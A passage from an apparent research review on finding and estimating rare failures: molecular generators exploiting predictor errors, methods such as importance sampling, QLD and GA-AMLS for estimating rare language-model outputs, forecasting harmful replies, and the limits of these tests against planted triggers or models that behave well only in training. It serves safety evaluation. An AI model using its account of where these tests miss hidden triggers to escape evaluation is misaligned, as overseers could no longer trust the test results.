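They ran it on 10,000 of the smallest molecules in QM9, a collection of about 130,000 small molecules with calculated properties. The average logP rose from 0.36 to 1.52 when the target was 3 and fell from 0.36 to −0.29 when the target was −3, which is about 44% and 19% of the distance to each target. And this was an easy test, since adding carbon atoms steadily raises estimated logP. *Sample Efficiency Matters* (Gao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) left logP out of its benchmark for that reason.

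Gao and colleagues found that many different SELFIES strings can decode to the same few molecules, because the rules that guarantee validity can cut a string short. A search may then change many symbols without changing the molecule.

Therrien, Sargent and Voznyy (2024), in *Using GNN property predictors as molecule generators*, built the valence rules into a relaxed graph instead. Their method, DIDgen, keeps a continuous weight for the bond between each pair of atoms and rounds it to a whole number of bonds. Ordinary rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so they used

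$$[x]_{\text{sloped}} = [x] + a\,(x - [x])$$

where $[x]$ is the nearest whole number and $a$ is a small slope. With $a = 0.1$, a weight of 1.4 becomes 1.04, which is nearly a single bond but still has a gradient. If the search raises the weight to 1.6, it becomes 1.96, nearly a double bond. To make the predictor less sensitive to the leftover fractions, they added a little noise around whole numbers during its training.

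DIDgen then determines each atom's element from its valence. An atom with four bonds is carbon, one with three is nitrogen and one with two is oxygen. If an oxygen atom gains a bond, it becomes nitrogen instead of an invalid oxygen with three bonds. A penalty discourages valences above four, and the search ignores any gradient that would add a bond to an atom that already has four.

A valid molecule may still be unrealistic. The software could not find any three-dimensional arrangement of the atoms for some of DIDgen's results, and Therrien and colleagues replaced those molecules with new ones. Nguyen and colleagues note that their check does not test whether a molecule could be made.

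### High scores without the property

DIDgen's main test concerned a molecule's energy gap, which affects the colour of light the molecule can emit. Therrien and colleagues trained a GCN on QM9 to predict the gap. Its average error on molecules outside its training data was 0.12 electronvolts (eV). They then generated 100 molecules for each of three target gaps, stopping each search only when the GCN predicted a gap within 0.01 eV of the target.

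All 300 molecules were therefore successes by the GCN's predictions. The researchers recalculated each gap with density functional theory (DFT), the slower physics calculation that had supplied the training data. They did the same for the molecules from JANUS, a genetic algorithm they ran once with the GCN's predictions and once with DFT alone.

| Molecules within 0.5 eV of the target by DFT (%) | Target 4.1 eV | Target 6.8 eV | Target 9.3 eV |
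|---|---|---|---|
| Random QM9 molecules | 3.4 | 24 | 6.0 |
| DIDgen, using the GCN | 46 | 50 | 34 |
| JANUS, using the GCN | 36 | 46 | 37 |
| JANUS, using DFT | 12.2 | 10.7 | 5.4 |

DFT confirmed only 130 of DIDgen's 300 molecules, even with a tolerance 50 times as wide as the one used in the search. The other 57% scored well but lacked the property. The GCN's average error on the generated molecules was about 0.8 eV, nearly seven times its usual error. JANUS did about as badly with the same GCN, with 119 of 300 confirmed, so the problem does not come from relaxation. It can affect any search that relies on an imperfect predictor, because the search can select inputs that the predictor gets wrong.

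Some of this error probably arose because the molecules were unlike the GCN's training data, but part of it had a clear pattern. Many of the molecules with the worst predictions contained two oxygen atoms bonded to each other. At the highest target, a group of these had a true gap of about 8 eV, but the GCN predicted about 9.3 eV for all of them. Although these molecules are failed designs for a chemist, they are the kind of result someone testing the GCN would search for, because they are valid inputs, confirmed by an independent calculation, that reveal a systematic error. Therrien and colleagues suggest retraining the predictor on such molecules.

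The predictor was still worth using, because the version of JANUS that used DFT directly found fewer good molecules. However, that version's percentages count every molecule it evaluated, including poor ones from early in the search.

Therrien and colleagues repeated the exercise with logP, generating 1,000 molecules for each of two ranges. According to a standard formula for estimating logP, 43.5% of the molecules generated for the range from −2.5 to −2 fell within it, compared with 14.4% for the range from 5 to 5.5. They note that a predictor that matched the formula perfectly would have given 100%. Two earlier methods that used the formula itself during the search reached about 86% in the low range and 55% to 62% in the high one.

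Few studies measure this failure directly. *Trustworthy Inverse Molecular Design via Alignment with Molecular Dynamics* also scores designs with a physics calculation, and contrasts this with earlier work that relied on a neural network's predictions. However, it gives each method ten tries per target and keeps only the closest result. If 40% of a method's designs were good, at least one of the ten would be good 99.4% of the time, so a best-of-ten score can hide how often the predictor was wrong.

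### Relaxation and genetic search compared

The broadest comparison is the benchmark by Gao and colleagues, which tested 25 methods on 23 design tasks, such as finding a molecule with a given chemical formula. Each method could have at most 10,000 molecules scored. The ranking depended on how good a method's best molecules were and how early it found them.

| Method | How it searches | Place out of 25 |
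|---|---|---|
| REINVENT | Trains a network to write SMILES strings, by reinforcement learning | 1 |
| Graph GA | Genetic algorithm on graphs | 2 |
| STONED | Genetic algorithm on SELFIES strings | 6 |
| SMILES GA | Genetic algorithm on SMILES strings | 8 |
| DST | Gradient on a relaxed tree of molecular fragments | 9 |
| Screening | Picks molecules at random from a library | 19 |
| PASITHEA | Gradient on relaxed SELFIES strings | 22 |

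PASITHEA did worse than picking molecules at random. DST did much better, but three of the genetic algorithms beat it. *Automatic chemical design using a data-driven continuous representation of molecules* (2016) describes another kind of relaxation, which trains one network to turn SMILES strings into vectors and another to turn vectors back into strings, so that a search can move through the vectors. The benchmark included a SELFIES version and a SMILES version of this approach, which came 18th and 20th.

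These rankings are a poor guide to how well the methods would work for testing a model whose weights are available. In the benchmark, the true score has no gradient, so PASITHEA and DST had to learn a predictor from the same 10,000 scored molecules and follow its gradient. They may have ranked low more because their predictors were bad than because their searches were. A tester with white-box access would have the exact gradient of the model under test. The comparison between DIDgen and JANUS is closer to that situation because both searched the same fixed GCN. In that comparison, DIDgen's relaxation and JANUS's genetic algorithm were about equally successful.

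None of these studies compares relaxation with discrete search at equal compute. Gao and colleagues limited the number of molecules scored, which leaves out the compute used to train networks and calculate gradients. Therrien and colleagues compared equal numbers of finished molecules. The studies offer even less evidence on worst cases, because all the searches aimed for a chosen property and none looked for the valid molecule on which a predictor is most wrong.

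## Estimating how often a rare behaviour occurs

A search that stops at its first success gives the same result whether a model has one trigger or a billion equally likely ones, although the model with a billion triggers will misbehave a billion times as often in use.

Counting failures among ordinary inputs measures their frequency directly, but only if some failures turn up. When a tester draws $n$ inputs and the probability of failure is far below $1/n$, the count is almost always zero. As Wu and Hilton point out, a tester who sees no failures cannot tell whether the probability is 10<sup>−10</sup> or 10<sup>−20</sup>. Seeing a failure by luck is also misleading. If the probability is 10<sup>−7</sup>, a tester who draws 65,536 inputs has a 0.7% chance of seeing a failure, and a single one would make the estimate about 150 times too high.

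Wu and Hilton call the problem low-probability estimation. Their version asks how often a language model $M$ picks a certain token $t$ as its most likely next token:

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[M(x) = t]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a specified distribution of inputs. The experiments used eight, including random English words, random Spanish words, pieces of Python code and strings of hexadecimal digits. The inputs were 21 to 34 tokens long, and nearly all tokens were drawn independently.

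The models were small transformers with one, two or four layers. Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution to get the true probabilities. They then chose up to 256 target tokens per distribution with probabilities between 10<sup>−9</sup> and 10<sup>−5</sup>, and gave each estimation method about 65,536 runs of the model.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws more often from promising inputs and then corrects for having done so. If $p(x)$ is the probability of an input under the original distribution and $q(x)$ is its probability under the new one, the estimate from $n$ draws is

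$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_k)}{q(x_k)}\, \mathbf{1}[M(x_k) = t]$$

The last factor is 1 if the input produces the target and 0 otherwise, so only hits count, each with weight $p/q$.

For example, suppose the only trigger has probability 10<sup>−6</sup>, and the new distribution draws it with probability 0.1. Each hit then has weight 10<sup>−6</sup> / 0.1 = 10<sup>−5</sup>. In 1,000 draws there are about 100 hits, so the estimate is about 100 × 10<sup>−5</sup> / 1,000 = 10<sup>−6</sup>, which is correct. The estimate typically varies by about 9% from one set of draws to another. Plain sampling would need about 110 million draws to be as precise.

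Now suppose there is a second trigger with probability 10<sup>−5</sup>, and the new distribution never draws it. The true total is 1.1 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, but the estimate is still 10<sup>−6</sup>, eleven times too low. The tester could not detect this error from the results, because the 100 or so hits look the same as before.

Giving the second trigger a tiny chance of being drawn makes the estimate correct on average but hardly helps in practice. If the new distribution draws it with probability 10<sup>−6</sup>, each draw of it has weight 10. In 999 out of 1,000 experiments, the tester never sees it and gets an estimate eleven times too low. In the remaining experiment, a single draw of it raises the estimate to about 0.01, roughly 900 times too high.

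### Choosing promising inputs with gradients

Wu and Hilton's simpler method, ITGIS, changes the probability of each token separately. It uses the same kind of gradient estimate that coordinate-gradient methods use to rank swaps, but averages it over many inputs. The new probability of token $v$ at position $i$ is

$$q_i(v) \ \propto\ p_i(v)\, \exp\big(s_i(v)/T\big)$$

where $s_i(v)$ is the average predicted effect of that token on the model's score for the target, and $T$ controls how strongly the method favours promising tokens. If a token has an original probability of 1% and its predicted effect is 2 points higher than that of every other token, its new probability at $T = 1$ is about 7%. ITGIS then draws inputs from the new distribution, recalculates the gradients and repeats.

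ITGIS shares GBDA's weakness of choosing each position independently, so it cannot express a rule such as that the last two tokens must match.

The other method, MHIS, takes a random walk through complete inputs. At each step it picks a position and uses the gradient to propose a new token, much as GCG does. It then accepts the change with a probability set so that, over a long walk, inputs with a high score for the target come up more often by a known amount. MHIS can therefore favour combinations of tokens that produce a high score together.

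### Extrapolating from activations

Both methods need to find inputs that produce the target, and if they find none, they estimate its probability as zero. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into a 256-bit code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen code, but we can easily estimate the code's probability as about 2<sup>−256</sup> by treating the codes as random.

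Their main alternative, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), works with activations, the internal numbers the model uses to calculate its scores for the next token. QLD records the activations for 65,536 ordinary inputs and splits each input's activations into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, giving about 4.3 billion artificial sets of activations, and calculates what share of them would produce the target.

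Suppose the target appears only when both parts are unusually large, and each part is independently that large on one input in 1,000. The true probability is 10<sup>−6</sup>, so 65,536 inputs will probably include no example. But about 66 of them will have a large first part, and about 66 will have a large second part. Pairing every first part with every second part gives 4.3 billion combinations, of which about 4,300 are hits, so the estimate is the correct 10<sup>−6</sup>.

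This works only if the parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. If the two parts were always large together, the true probability would be 10<sup>−3</sup>. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, it improved and then levelled off at a worse result than importance sampling, so the independence assumption probably limited it.

The paper also tests a simple baseline. It fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest other score, then uses that distribution to estimate the chance that the target scores highest.

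### Importance sampling wins the original test

Wu and Hilton measured errors with a loss that is 0 for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high and 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low. The table shows the average loss over the eight distributions. The first row is for a method that makes the same estimate for every target, which is about the best that plain sampling could do here.

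| Average loss | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling gave the best estimates on all three models. ITGIS did best on the smallest, and MHIS on the other two. Wu and Hilton suggest that combinations of tokens matter more in larger models, which would favour MHIS. On the four-layer model, MHIS was typically wrong by a factor of about five, compared with a factor of 14 for the best constant estimate.

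The importance-sampling methods also used more compute. They needed gradients and a separate search for every target, while QLD used the same 65,536 samples for all the targets in a distribution.

Many of the estimates were also exactly zero, which makes this loss infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of the other targets. A tester would not normally have those probabilities, since the method is supposed to estimate them.

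### A stricter evaluation and a new sampler

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeats the comparison without this adjustment and fixes a bug in the public code that had made QLD's results worse. It also introduces a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero and lets the tester choose how much more to penalise underestimates than overestimates. With equal penalties, the loss is about 3 for an estimate that is off by a factor of ten in either direction, and about 16 for one that is off by a factor of a hundred.

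They also introduced a sampler, GA-AMLS, that reaches rare activations in stages. It starts with 2,000 sets of activations from ordinary inputs and scores each by how close the target is to being the model's top choice. It keeps the best 40%, copies them until there are 2,000 again, and moves each copy around at random without letting its score fall below the current threshold. Then it raises the threshold and repeats until the target is the top choice. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept at each stage, so fifteen stages at 40% give about 10<sup>−6</sup>.

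The random moves have to keep the activations realistic, or the sampler would count activations that the model never produces. GA-AMLS fits a probability distribution to the activations from ordinary inputs and uses the distribution's gradient to move the copies towards typical values.

| Average loss, equal penalties | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 455.9 | 453.0 | 380.2 |
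| ITGIS | 225.3 | 443.0 | 706.7 |
| QLD | 67.3 | 53.7 | 47.0 |
| GA-AMLS | 17.3 | 50.8 | 27.6 |

Importance sampling went from first place to last, largely because its estimates of zero now counted in full. Under Parulekar and Liu's formula, the penalty for a zero is about 30 when the true probability is 10<sup>−9</sup> and about 3,400 when it is 10<sup>−5</sup>. These penalties depend on a constant they chose, so the size of the gap means little, but zero is clearly a poor estimate for an event that happens once in 100,000 inputs.

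GA-AMLS did best when the loss penalised overestimates and underestimates equally, although its lead on the two-layer model was negligible. When the loss penalised underestimates much more heavily, QLD did best on all three models, with a loss of 857 against 4,547 on the four-layer model. QLD tends to overestimate, which that loss penalises less. The best method therefore depends on whether the tester is more worried about missing a danger or raising a false alarm.

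The true probabilities of the rarest targets are also uncertain. A probability of 10<sup>−9</sup> corresponds to about four hits in 4.3 billion inputs, so the measured value has a standard error of about 48%. Parulekar and Liu found that GA-AMLS did not always keep its lead when they removed the targets with the fewest hits. For targets with at least 2,000 hits, QLD was better on the two larger models.

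GA-AMLS took about 300 to 400 times as long as QLD, or nearly seven minutes per target on the two-layer model. Its estimates can also be far too low if the fitted distribution makes extreme activations too unlikely. In a small test on hexadecimal strings, 92% of the estimates were at least a thousand times too low when the fitted distribution was a bell curve, compared with 8% for the distribution Parulekar and Liu normally used. Like an embedding-space attack, GA-AMLS may also reach internal states that no real text produces. Parulekar and Liu recommend checking its estimates against real inputs and do not treat them as a safety guarantee.

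### Forecasting from a small test

The estimates so far are for models that always give the same answer to a given input. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues allowed for random replies. They defined a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a reply to it shows the behaviour, and used the highest probabilities in a small test to predict the highest one in a much larger deployment.

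The method converts each elicitation probability $p$ to a score, $-\log(-\log p)$, and fits a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high. Extending the line gives a forecast of the highest elicitation probability in a larger set of queries. Suppose the highest probability is about 10<sup>−8</sup> among 100 queries and 10<sup>−4</sup> among 1,000. The exponent has halved with a tenfold increase in queries, so the line predicts about 10<sup>−2</sup> among 10,000 queries and 10<sup>−1</sup> among 100,000.

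The main tests used requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. Jones and colleagues compared the line, which is fitted to only the highest scores, with a baseline that fits a bell curve to all of them. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
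| Share of queries above a threshold, from 1,000 queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one such reply, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability among 90,000 queries, made from 900 queries, were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. If the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The line gave too low a forecast 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

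Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed reply because that takes a single run of the model, but many other replies could reveal the same information. Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of any harmful reply to a given query. They use importance sampling, drawing replies from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful ones more often, then weighting the replies to correct for the alteration. This method matched plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10<sup>−4</sup>.

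They also found that ordinary rewording could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another. Estimates from a random 30% of their 7,725 reworded queries did predict the highest risks among the other 70%. But each request had 25 versions, and a random split presumably put versions of the same request on both sides, so the test is weak evidence about how well such estimates would predict risks for new kinds of request.

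### What the estimates assume about the inputs

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Even then, a small test can miss a rare kind of query. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, built a test in which 0.32% of the prompts were of an especially effective kind. A sample of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. When the sample contains none, the line is fitted only to ordinary prompts and the forecast is too low.

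Schwarzer and Niekum took real user messages marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was again too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. They propose fine-tuning models to make their worst failures easier to forecast. In one small model, this reduced the forecast's squared error on these prompts by a factor of 3.2.

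Forecasts are even less reliable if the mix of queries changes after testing. Schwarzer and Niekum proved that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still have very different worst cases once the deployment is large enough.

Wu and Hilton's distributions treat tokens as independent, which they are not in real text, so a probability of 10<sup>−7</sup> for random English words may be far from the probability for English sentences. Wu and Hilton suggest using another language model to generate the inputs, but ITGIS would not work with such a distribution and MHIS would need changes.

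Eshra and colleagues make the choice of distribution explicit. Their method, RareTrap, turns random vectors into prompts by finding the nearest tokens in a separate language model. It then moves towards worse behaviour in stages, as GA-AMLS does. Every step uses a real prompt and needs only the tested model's reply, so the method also worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With as few as 200 prompts, it could estimate how often a model gives extremely long replies. They present the results as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as estimates of how often users will see the behaviour.

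### When somebody is searching

A low probability gives little protection against someone looking for the behaviour. In the earlier example, the trigger had a probability of 10<sup>−6</sup> among ordinary inputs, but the tester's new distribution produced it in one draw out of ten. An attacker could draw from that distribution too, and would have no reason to reweight the results. Jones and colleagues therefore limit their forecasts to people who do not adapt their queries to the model.

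Searching has the opposite problem. Jones and colleagues note that it can find failures too rare to matter in ordinary use. It can also miss failures if it gets stuck or looks at the wrong kind of input. Importance sampling then misses the same failures, because it can count only the triggers it draws. QLD does not need to find a trigger, but it would probably miss a planted one that puts the model in a state unlike any that the ordinary samples produce.

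Wu and Hilton suggest using a very broad distribution to detect a model that behaves well only in training. Every input that the model could receive after deployment, including any an attacker might choose, would have some chance of appearing. But the probability of any one input would then be extremely small. If all ten-token inputs from their models' vocabulary are equally likely, a single trigger has a probability of about 10<sup>−47</sup>, while the rarest targets in their tests had probabilities of about 10<sup>−9</sup>.
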